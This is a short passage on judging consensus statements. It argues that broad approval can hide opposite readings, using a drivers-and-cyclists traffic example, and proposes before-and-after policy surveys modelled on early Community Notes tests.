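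*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) suggests that a good consensus should cover the points that matter most to the discussion, not just those with the widest approval. This criterion would lower the score of a popular remark about something nobody was arguing over. It would not lower the score of a vague statement about the central issue, such as "respecting residents" in a dispute about traffic, because the statement is still relevant.

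A better test is to ask people what they think they have agreed to. Suppose 95% of drivers and 95% of cyclists support the statement about traffic, but 90% of the drivers think it rules out closing the high street and 90% of the cyclists think it requires closing it. Contention over its meaning is then nearly as high as it can be, and the agreement will end when the council acts. If both groups expect the same thing, the statement has resolved some of their disagreement.

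The early surveys for Community Notes included a test of this kind. They asked readers whether a note was helpful, and other people whether they agreed with the claim it was correcting. A merely inoffensive note could do well on the first question but would not change people's answers to the second. To test a consensus statement in the same way, researchers could ask people which of several specific policies they accept, before and after reading it, and see whether the two sides accept more of the same ones afterwards.
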